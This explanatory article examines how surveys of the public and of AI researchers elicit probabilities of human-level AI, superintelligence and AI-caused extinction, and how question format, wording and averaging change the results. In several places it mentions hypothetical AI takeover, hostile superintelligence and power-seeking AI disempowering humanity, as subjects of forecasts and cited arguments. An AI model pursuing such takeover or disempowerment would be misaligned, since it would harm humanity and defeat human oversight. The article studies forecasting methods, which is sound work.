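# Estimating the chance of human-level, superintelligent and hostile AI: how surveys measure it and how the answers shift

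## What the surveys ask and how answers are recorded

Surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) collect people's estimates of how likely machines are to match human abilities, to exceed them, and to end up harming or displacing humanity. Such surveys date back to at least 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). He asked how soon they expected computers to show adult human intelligence, and how large they thought the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" was. Today academics, pollsters and research organisations put such questions to the general public, AI researchers and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Much of the debate centres on P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment.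 According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for estimating it, and people differ in what they count as doom.

A figure for AI risk means little until we know which event the researchers named and what kind of answer they allowed. Suppose someone believes that AI might destroy us but probably won't. She may circle 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, type 5% in a box for a percentage, pick "5 to 20%" from a list of ranges, or write 10,000 in a blank after the words "1 in". Her belief is the same on all four forms, yet 5% is five hundred times as large as 1 in 10,000, and the 3 isn't a probability.

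### The events

Most surveys deal with some mix of human-level AI, superintelligence, and AI that turns against people or destroys them.

Human-level AI can do roughly what humans can do, but surveys define it differently. Müller and Bostrom wanted a term with no history, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the term but gave it a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A machine that only matched the typical worker in most jobs would meet the older definition but not the newer one.

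Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was to follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 2 years, and within 30 years. Their question is about the speed of the transition, rather than the date superintelligence would arrive.

The last event is the most problematic because researchers have asked about several different things. In a 2016 experiment on his blog Slate Star Codex, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Scott Alexander asked how likely a superintelligent AI was to "turn hostile to humanity". He rightly asked separately whether a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans, since it could lose.

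AI could also cause a catastrophe without being hostile. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that an AI takeover requires only a conflict between the system's objectives and ours, for instance over energy or computing power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add human misuse, organisational failure and hasty deployment under competition as other possible causes. A respondent could therefore rate hostility as very unlikely and extinction as fairly likely without contradiction.

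"Extinct or disempowered" is a wider event again. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes extinction, so its probability can't be lower than that of extinction alone. How much higher it should be depends on what a respondent takes "disempowerment" to mean. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to get it back, though people might still live in material comfort. Not everyone would call that doom. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise of his argument, and grants that a reader could question it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites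 work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many fall well short of catastrophe.

In its 2022 forecasting tournament, which Hadshar describes, the Forecasting Research Institute instead defined events by how many people die or survive. An AI catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These definitions leave less room for interpretation, though they exclude a future in which humans live comfortably but have no power.

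### Ways of giving an answer

Rating scales are the easiest format to fill in, but their results are the hardest to interpret. One item in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). It measures an attitude, so researchers can't convert a 5 into a percentage. Alexander's scales came closer to measuring probability because he asked "how likely", but the steps between ratings need not be equal, and the lowest rating has to cover both "impossible" and "one in a thousand". Researchers can use such scales to see whether a group has become more worried, but not to find out how probable the group thinks the event is.

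Using words instead of numbers doesn't help much. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, stress that verbal probabilities have no fixed numerical meaning, and people often translate them into figures that the speaker didn't intend. Definitions of "unlikely" also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 0 to 33%, Grace and colleagues used it for 10 to 40%, and Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used it for 5 to 20%.

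Respondents who type a percentage can in principle give any number, but answers between 0 and 1% require decimals, and few people think in decimals of a percent. Someone who feels that the chance is tiny but real may type 1 because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked for a probability between 0 and 1 with "as many decimal places as you need", though his respondents were language models, the software behind chatbots, rather than people.

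Some survey forms don't accept fractions of a percent. Müller and Bostrom used a drop-down menu for their question on superintelligence, in steps of 1% starting from 0%. For a respondent who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000, the closest options were 0%, which denies the possibility, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Their question on the long-run effect of HLMI used the same 1% steps and offered five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The percentages had to add up to 100, which usefully made respondents weigh the bad outcome against the others.

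A slider saves people typing but gives them less control. The paper version is a printed line on which people mark a probability. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that medical experts felt uneasy marking their estimates on a line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1, because it gave them so little to go by. When they put several marks on one line, they also seemed to adjust them towards a pleasing spacing. A line is unusable for very small probabilities, because 1 in 10,000 on a ten-centimetre line lies a hundredth of a millimetre from the end.

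Choosing a range is quick and manageable for a general audience. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)". To calculate averages, they replaced each range with its midpoint, so everyone in the lowest range counted as 2.5%, even a person who would have said 1 in 10,000, which is 250 times lower. This coding also distorts changes of mind. A move from 4% to 6% counts as ten points because it crosses a boundary, but a move from 21% to 39% counts as no change because both answers fall in the same range.

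Odds, in the form "1 in 10,000" or "1 in 10 million", are the only common format designed for very small chances. However, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) warn in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is the larger risk, because 700 is the larger number. They also report that people generally perceive a percentage as less risky than the equivalent frequency, so "5%" sounds milder than "1 in 20". Researchers who ask for odds often give examples, such as the odds of a rare accident, and these can act as anchors that pull answers towards them. Lay people have given far lower estimates of the chance of extinction as odds than as percentages.

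### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Questions about when human-level AI will arrive come in two forms. Respondents give either the probability that it will arrive by a given year (a fixed-year question) or the year by which they think it will have arrived with a given probability (a fixed-probability question).

A respondent in 2026 might put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. She would answer 50% if asked "How likely is it by 2045?" and 2045 if asked "By what year is it 50% likely?" Both answers describe the same point on her probability curve, so the choice of question wouldn't matter for someone who really had such a curve in mind.

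Most people probably don't have a ready-made forecast. They form an answer on the spot, and the numbers in the question can influence it. Naming 2036 in a question makes that year look like a serious candidate. Asking for the year of 50% probability implies that the probability will eventually reach 50%. A respondent who thinks it will never rise above 40% can give a probability for any fixed year, but can't name a year when it reaches 50%. Müller and Bostrom added a "never" box for such people but left the "never" answers out of the averages, so their average dates describe only those who named a year. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for probabilities by fixed years and the other half for the years when fixed probabilities would be reached. Each person gave three pairs of year and probability, to which the researchers fitted a smooth curve.

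### Conditional questions and the chain rule

Many of these questions begin with "assume". Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then asked how good or bad it would be. These conditional answers leave out respondents' doubts about whether HLMI will come, so they aren't overall estimates of the chance of disaster. Kestin and Soares took their wording on extinction from Grace and colleagues but told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who expects governments to step in could give a higher probability of extinction under that wording than under the original.

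The chain rule of probability connects conditional answers to an overall one. For the story in which AI reaches human level, becomes superintelligent, turns hostile and wins:

P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI) × P(superintelligence given that) × P(hostile given that) × P(humans lose given that)

Suppose a respondent gives 80%, 70%, 20% and 50%. The product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.056, or 5.6%. If the researcher had asked her to assume superintelligence, she would have said 20% × 50% = 10%. Both figures follow from her answers, so a newspaper could report either as her view of the risk.

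The rule works only on survey answers that are probabilities. Alexander read his list of questions as a "conjunction of claims", which is reasonable for finding the claim people doubt most, but multiplying ratings out of 10 gives a meaningless number. Errors also multiply, so if our respondent overstates each of her four probabilities by a fifth, the product will be roughly double what it should be.

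The main caution is that the chain covers only one route to catastrophe. If she sees a 2% chance of catastrophe through misuse or a slow loss of control when this chain breaks, she has to add 2% of the remaining 94.4%, or about 1.9 points, for a total of about 7.5%.

### Mean and median

If five people put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 20%. The 82% answer raises the mean above the other four answers.

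Answers about AI risk tend to have a long tail of high values, since nobody can answer below zero and there is plenty of room above 5%. Dates have a similar tail of late years. Müller and Bostrom's survey allowed no year before 2012 but offered years up to 5000.

Neither average is the correct one. The median is resistant to a few extreme answers, so it can also miss real change. If the people at 10% and 82% move up to 30% and 95%, the median stays at 5% while the mean rises from 20% to 26.6%. The mean barely moves when very low answers change. If the lowest answer drops from 1% to 1 in 10,000, the mean falls only from 20% to 19.8%.

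### When a survey becomes an experiment

The obvious way to test whether an argument changes people's estimates is to survey them before and after they hear it. Kestin and Soares did this with the audience of a talk at Harvard, using identical questions both times. The weakness of this design is that estimates can change for reasons other than the argument. People may think harder the second time, correct a careless first answer, or give the answer they sense the researcher hopes for, which psychologists call a demand effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience, having just heard a speaker argue that AI could end humanity, may have felt social pressure to raise their numbers.

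A comparison group deals with some of this. The researcher assigns people at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, and gives one group the argument and the other a control text on an unrelated subject. If both groups start at 10%, and the first ends at 16% and the second at 13%, the argument accounts for about 3 points of the first group's rise, and the other 3 would have occurred without it. Alexander sorted his readers by the last digit of their birth dates, which is close to random because that digit is unrelated to opinions about AI. A fifth of them got the control text, an essay on whether we live in a simulation.

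Control texts don't remove demand effects, though. A reader of Alexander's blog objected that participants could easily tell the irrelevant essay from the persuasive ones, so some might raise their ratings out of politeness. As a precaution, Alexander had asked only half of the sample for ratings beforehand, so the other half could not anchor on an earlier answer. But they could still give a high rating to be polite.

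### Reliability and validity

A survey question is reliable if the same people give similar answers when asked again a few weeks later, provided nothing relevant has happened in between. Researchers can measure this test-retest reliability directly, and some have done so for questions about AI risk. A question is valid if the answers reflect the belief it is supposed to measure. Validity is much harder to establish because nobody can observe the belief and compare it with the answer.

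An answer can be reliable without being valid. Someone who has no view on AI but always types 5% to mean "small" will give the same number every time. In a purer example, Kauk put his question to each language model five times and calculated how closely the answers agreed, but cautioned that "model outputs are not beliefs". An answer that changes from week to week, however, can't be a good measure of a belief that hasn't changed.

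Comparing formats is one of the few practical checks on validity. If a person always answers 5% on percentage forms and 1 in 10,000 on odds forms, retesting her in the same format won't reveal a problem, but at least one of the answers must misstate her belief.

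## Polls of the American public on human-level AI and extinction

In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI through the polling company YouGov. Their survey is a good baseline because they asked for probabilities as percentages, whereas many later pollsters have asked people to choose between answers in words.

Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can "perform almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". According to GovAI's chapter on this part of the survey, *High-level machine intelligence*, they told respondents to include tasks that take subtle common sense, such as asking the questions a travel agent would ask, and to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. Respondents then gave the probability that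 such machines would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years.

The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, but people disagreed widely. For 2028, a quarter of respondents said 30% or less and another quarter said 70% or more. Among the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering, the medians were similar for the first two dates (50% and 70%) but lower for 2068 (73%).

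AI researchers expected a much longer wait than the public did. Zhang and Dafoe compared their results with a 2016 survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues, averaging the respondents' fitted curves within each group. The public's average curve reached 50% in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061.

Different definitions could explain some of that 35-year gap, because Grace and colleagues had asked about machines that beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted this because they thought the gap was too large and because they had found similar results in a 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents in the pilot gave median chances of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. Zhang and Dafoe described the pilot as using the researchers' definition, but the wording they printed describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human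 being". That is much easier to meet than the researchers' definition, so the pilot can't show how the public would have answered the stricter question. The public probably does expect human-level AI sooner than researchers do, but 35 years may overstate the difference. A study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which GovAI also cites, found a 22-year gap between AI experts and readers of a news article about AI.

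Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to suppose that HLMI could be developed one day and to choose what long-run effect they expected it to have on humanity. Of the respondents, 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", the option that mentioned possible human extinction. Only 5% chose "extremely good", and 18% said they didn't know. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question but had them give a probability for each outcome. The researchers gave "extremely bad" an average probability of 9%.

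The public's 12% and the researchers' 9% are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of people who expected an extremely bad outcome and the second is the probability researchers gave it. If every American had given that outcome a 9% chance, hardly anyone would have chosen it as the one they expected, and the poll would have shown a figure near zero. Zhang and Dafoe made a fairer comparison by scoring the outcomes from −2 to 2. The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08, so the public leaned slightly towards expecting harm and the researchers slightly towards expecting benefit.

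### Rethink Priorities' poll of 2023

In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Seventeen percent said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", or 44% in all. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thought these figures perhaps surprisingly high and ran its own version of the poll that April.

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. People who sign up for such sites aren't typical Americans, so Rethink Priorities estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and weighted the predicted answers to match the national population. A check that accounted for how often people use the internet gave almost the same results.

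YouGov did not specify a time frame, so some of its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 years and the next 50. It also used different labels, from "not at all likely" through "slightly likely" and "moderately likely" to "highly likely" and above. 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

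Part of the fall from 44% to 22% is expected because extinction at any time is more probable than extinction within 50 years. The answer labels probably contributed too. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might tick "somewhat likely" on YouGov's form and "slightly likely" on Rethink Priorities' form, and only the first answer would count towards the headline figure. Rethink Priorities changed the time frame and the labels together and drew its sample from a different place, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

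Rethink Priorities also objected to a YouGov question in which 18% of respondents said they were "very concerned" and 28% "somewhat concerned" that AI might end the human race. People could answer "very concerned" because they think extinction is probable, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because they often worry about it. When Rethink Priorities asked separately how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% answered a little or not at all. The 46% who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction therefore weren't necessarily anxious about it.

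Far more respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence than to cause human extinction. In all, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people, and only 15% thought it "not at all likely". Many Americans, then, accept the early steps of the argument that superintelligence will destroy humanity but doubt its conclusion, at least over the next 50 years.

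Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%. The 4% is a poor measure of how much risk people see in AI, because the question counted only each person's top choice. If every respondent had ranked AI second, it would have scored zero. In August 2025 YouGov let people pick up to three causes, and 55% chose nuclear war and 26% a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The two polls are more than two years apart, but the extra choices are the obvious reason the pandemic figure tripled while nuclear war rose by less than a third.

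Rethink Priorities also used the poll to check whether people were reporting their own beliefs honestly. People may understate a belief that makes them look unhinged, or overstate one that makes them look well informed, but they have less reason to misreport what they think others believe. So the poll included a question about what share of Americans would call AI extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. Rethink Priorities estimated a median guess of 13% and a mean of 18%, compared with the 9% who had said so themselves. Some respondents might have been hiding their own fears, but it might equally be that people overestimate how worried others are. Rethink Priorities couldn't tell which explanation was right.

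The Rethink Priorities poll differed most from an earlier poll on the general question of whether AI would do more good than harm. It found that 48% of adults expected more good, whereas Monmouth University had found 9% in January 2023. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities had also offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to answer that the two would be equal.

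### The polls of 2025 and 2026

The most recent poll on extinction surveyed 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument* from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 25% in the title is the share of all voters polled who said this and didn't name AI among their two most important issues, which only 6% of all voters did.

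Voters who call extinction likely but don't treat AI as a leading issue may still care about it, since a person can expect extinction in a century or two and worry more about this year's rent. But the mismatch raises doubt about what they mean by "likely". If a quarter of the electorate really believed that AI would probably kill everyone within their lifetimes, we'd expect more than 6% to treat it as a leading issue. The difference between the 27% and YouGov's 44% from 2023 doesn't show that Americans have become less worried, because the two polls differ in wording and in whom they sampled.

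Polls appear to contradict each other on whether AI will surpass human intelligence. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Of these, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). Two and a half years earlier, 67% of Rethink Priorities' respondents had thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. It would be odd if Americans had become more sceptical while AI systems improved so quickly.

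A likelier explanation is that people tend to go along with whichever statement the pollster puts to them, especially when they have no firm view. Verbal answer options make this easy. A respondent who thinks there is a 55% chance that AI never surpasses us can call that "somewhat likely" and the opposite "moderately likely" without contradicting herself. If she had to give percentages, 55% for one would commit her to 45% for the other.

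Asking about a specific cause can also raise reported concern. In an earlier YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, before the pollsters mentioned any causes. YouGov found more concern about several specific causes, including AI. If these answers were probabilities, they would be inconsistent, because extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction in general. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than the broader event that contains it. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, concern was 41%, no higher than some of YouGov's figures for AI alone.

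Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare. It relies on two questions that YouGov asks twice a year, one about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence and one about people's fear of losing their jobs to automation.

YouGov has also asked about extinction several times. In June 2025 it polled 1,112 adult citizens, and YouGov (2025) reports that 43% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 37% in March. MarketingProfs reports 36% for a YouGov poll from November and December 2024 that appears to have used the same wording. The margin of error in June was about 4 points. If March's was similar, the margin of error for the change is nearly 6 points, which the 6-point rise only just exceeds. YouGov's 2023 figure was 46%, which suggests that concern fell and then recovered, though YouGov may have asked the question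 differently then.

The most reliable trends concern feelings about AI in general. Since December 2022, Pew Research Center (2026) has used identical wording to ask whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three summers. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice, first in February and March and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error.

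The totals held steady, but individuals' answers shifted a lot. Annenberg compared each person's two answers, given four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that people's positions relative to one another hadn't changed. Neither organisation measured likelihood. Concern could stay flat while people's estimates of the chance of extinction doubled, if most of the people already concerned were thinking about jobs or privacy.

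### What "somewhat likely" leaves out

Rethink Priorities' 22% for extinction within 50 years is, like Zhang and Dafoe's 12%, a share of people and not a probability.

The poll for *The Argument* only narrows the average estimate to somewhere between about 13.5% and 63.5%, assuming that every voter who said "likely" meant a chance of more than 50% and that everyone else had a lower figure in mind. The average would be about 13.5% if the 27% who said "likely" were all barely above 50% and the rest were at zero. It would be about 63.5% if the 27% were certain of extinction and the rest were barely below 50%.

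Even that assumes that people agree on what "likely" means. If some voters use it for anything above 20%, perhaps because 20% is a high chance of humanity ending, the lowest possible average drops to 5.4%. One reason to suspect this is that when lay people type a percentage for the chance of human extinction from any cause, the median is only 5%, which is hard to reconcile with 44% of the public calling extinction from AI alone somewhat or very likely.

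Verbal answers also miss some changes of opinion, as ranges do. A person whose estimate rises sixfold after reading about AI, from 2% to 12%, might say "slightly likely" both times.

The chain rule of probability doesn't work on answers given in words, which is their biggest drawback for anyone who wants to test an argument step by step. Nobody can combine Rethink Priorities' answers on superhuman intelligence and on extinction to calculate how probable people think extinction is if AI does surpass us. Percentages would allow that calculation, provided that both questions covered the same period.

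Verbal answer options don't force people to invent a number. Rethink Priorities worried that its questions might produce "pseudo-opinions" from people who had never thought about the subject, and asking for percentages wouldn't solve that problem. Some researchers do collect numerical forecasts from ordinary people, including the Forecasting Research Institute, which has a public sample in its LEAP panel. But the way a pollster asks for the number can also change the answer.

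### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

A survey on a related topic shows how large this effect can be. In May 2024 Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience. They defined this as being able to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. A machine could match humans at every job without feeling anything, so the results aren't forecasts of human-level AI. But respondents also had to forecast something they had no experience of, and Dreksler and colleagues split them between the two question formats.

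Some respondents gave a probability for each of three fixed years. The public's medians were 5% for 2024 (the chance that such a system already existed), 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. The other respondents gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The public's median years were 2030, 2050 and 2075, and the researchers' were 2030, 2050 and 2100.

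To compare the formats, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. Earlier studies, including Zhang and Dafoe's, had used a simple family of curves that often can't pass through all three points. Dreksler and colleagues tried several families with more flexible shapes in turn, but all of them failed for about 9% of respondents.

With the public and the researchers combined, the two formats gave similar average probabilities for 2050, at 50% among people who answered by year and 53% among those who answered by probability. The averages differed more for 2034, at 38% against 28%, and for 2100, at 65% against 77%. The medians differed even more, at 30% against 14% for 2034 and 70% against 94% for 2100. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats, but they tested only the year in which each person's curve reached 50%, which is about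 where the two formats' average curves meet.

People who name years produce steeper probability curves than people who give percentages, starting lower and finishing closer to certainty. The wording of the questions largely explains the difference. Anyone who says that the probability will reach 10% in 2030 implies that it is below 10% now. Members of the public who gave percentages were not constrained in this way, and on average they put the chance that a system with subjective experience already existed at 16%.

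The form also had no option for "never". In a separate question, Dreksler and colleagues asked everyone how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, and the public's median answer was 25%. Someone who believes that can't consistently name a year by which the probability reaches 90%, but the question required one. Sceptics could enter a very distant year, but the results may underrepresent them because answers of 9999 and above were left out. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made the forecasts too early.

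If the same pattern holds for human-level AI, asking about fixed years may have raised Zhang and Dafoe's 54% figure for 2028. If respondents had been asked to name years instead, their answers might have given a lower figure for 2028 and a higher one for 2068.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked both groups to guess the median answer that AI researchers and the public would give. Each respondent guessed in the format they had just used.

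| Median being guessed | Actual | AI researchers' guess | Public's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, probability by 2034 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Public, probability by 2034 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| AI researchers, year of 50% probability | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 |
| Public, year of 50% probability | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |

The guesses in the table are medians. When guessing percentages, the public and the experts both guessed too high for their own group and for the other. When guessing years, each group was right about itself but wrongly expected the other to forecast an earlier date for conscious machines.

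Dreksler and colleagues couldn't say whether the question format or the subject caused these errors. People who have no idea what others think may fall back on a round number. When asked for a percentage they often choose 50%, which was far too high here, and when asked for a year they may choose 2050, which happened to be right.

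## Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures on what AI researchers expect come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues wrote up in full for a journal in 2025, is the best documented. Two popular claims come from it. One is that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, and the other is that machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at everything by 2047. The survey also produced a date of 2116 for what looks like nearly the same event.

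### Who answered, and which questions they got

Grace and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses in October 2023, or 15% of the working addresses.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Before the main mailing, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. They then offered $50 to everyone because many more people in the paid group had responded. The survey took about 16 minutes.

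Respondents were randomly assigned topics, one of two formats for the timing questions and a wording of the extinction question, so none of them saw every question. A large difference in answers between two versions of a question therefore reflects the wording.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent's three pairs of year and probability contribute to the survey's headline date. A researcher in the fixed-probability half might give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2028, 2043 and 2073. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports these as the median answers in the raw data.

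Three points don't say what she thinks about 2033 or 2047, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to them. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers fix the curve, a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ.

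Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. The fitting procedure looks for the k and θ that make the squared errors as small as possible, which for our researcher means minimising

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)².

The best fit has a shape of about 1.58 and a scale of about 15.6 years. The resulting curve gives 9.6%, 50.5% and 89.5% at her three dates, very close to her answers. It also gives probabilities she never stated, such as 24% by 2033 and 59% by 2047.

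The fit is worse for other respondents, because a curve with two parameters can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who answered 90% for 150 years, where the fitted curve is at 99.98%, a change in odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. He attributes this to the fitting method, which minimizes squared errors and so treats the difference as small. But when he used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the overall forecast hardly changed, so this flaw isn't a good reason to dismiss the headline dates.

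Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The 50% date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Suppose nine people gave our researcher's answers and a tenth wrote "never", which the survey coded as 100 million years. The tenth person adds practically nothing to the average in any relevant year, so the average is nine-tenths of the curve the other nine share. It reaches 50% in 2045, when the shared curve reaches 55.6%. Without the tenth person, it would reach 50% in 2043.

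Averaging the ten people's dates instead would put HLMI about ten million years away. This problem also occurs in the raw data, where the median answer among people who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about HLMI, which is defined by tasks. The other was about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

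The aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 but of full automation only in 2116, even though jobs are made of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The curve fitting didn't create this gap, since it also appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probability format, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years and of full automation in 70. In the fixed-year format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

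Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecast for full automation is 69 years later than the one for HLMI. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher who fears a war or a ban on AI could then consistently give a later date for full automation. But disruption would have to be very likely and last very long to add that many years.

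Another possible explanation is that respondents thought about particular jobs before they answered the question about full automation. They first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. This seems the most plausible explanation, though nobody has isolated its effect.

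Respondents may also have read the two definitions differently than the survey's designers intended. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that "occupations" may make people think of physical work more than "tasks" does, or that some respondents gave the date when firms would replace their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspects that researchers chose not to think too hard about the question, and asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations.

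Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years implied by the HLMI question than to the 93 years for full automation, which makes the full-automation date of 2116 look like the odder of the two answers. The comparison is rough, because it concerns single areas of AI and ignores any acceleration.

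Adamczewski thinks it is a mistake to quote either date alone, and found that the 2047 figure has had far more publicity. He combined the two questions and took the median of people's curves instead of the mean, though he has very little confidence that the median is the better average here. This puts the chance that AI can automate all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2047 and 2073 figures come from the same survey answers, so the gap between them gives an idea of how much the analyst's choices matter.

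The answer format also made a large difference. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they named years for fixed probabilities, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The table compares the median fixed-year answers with the curve we fitted to the median fixed-probability answers.

| Chance of HLMI by | Fixed-year answers | Curve from fixed-probability answers |
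|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 10% | 24% |
| 2043 | 30% | 50% |
| 2063 | 50% | 82% |

The fixed-year answers are lower at all three dates. For conscious AI, Dreksler and colleagues found that fixed-year answers were higher in the near future, so it is unclear whether Zhang and Dafoe's fixed-year questions raised or lowered the public's estimate for 2028. Grace and colleagues also got later dates from fixed-year questions in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which format is more accurate and give the two equal weight, so 2047 combines the answers of two groups whose estimates are 17 years apart.

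### How likely is extinction?

Near the end of the survey, each person was asked for one of three probabilities: that future AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, that human inability to control AI would do so, or that AI advances would do so within a hundred years. Everyone also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

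| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

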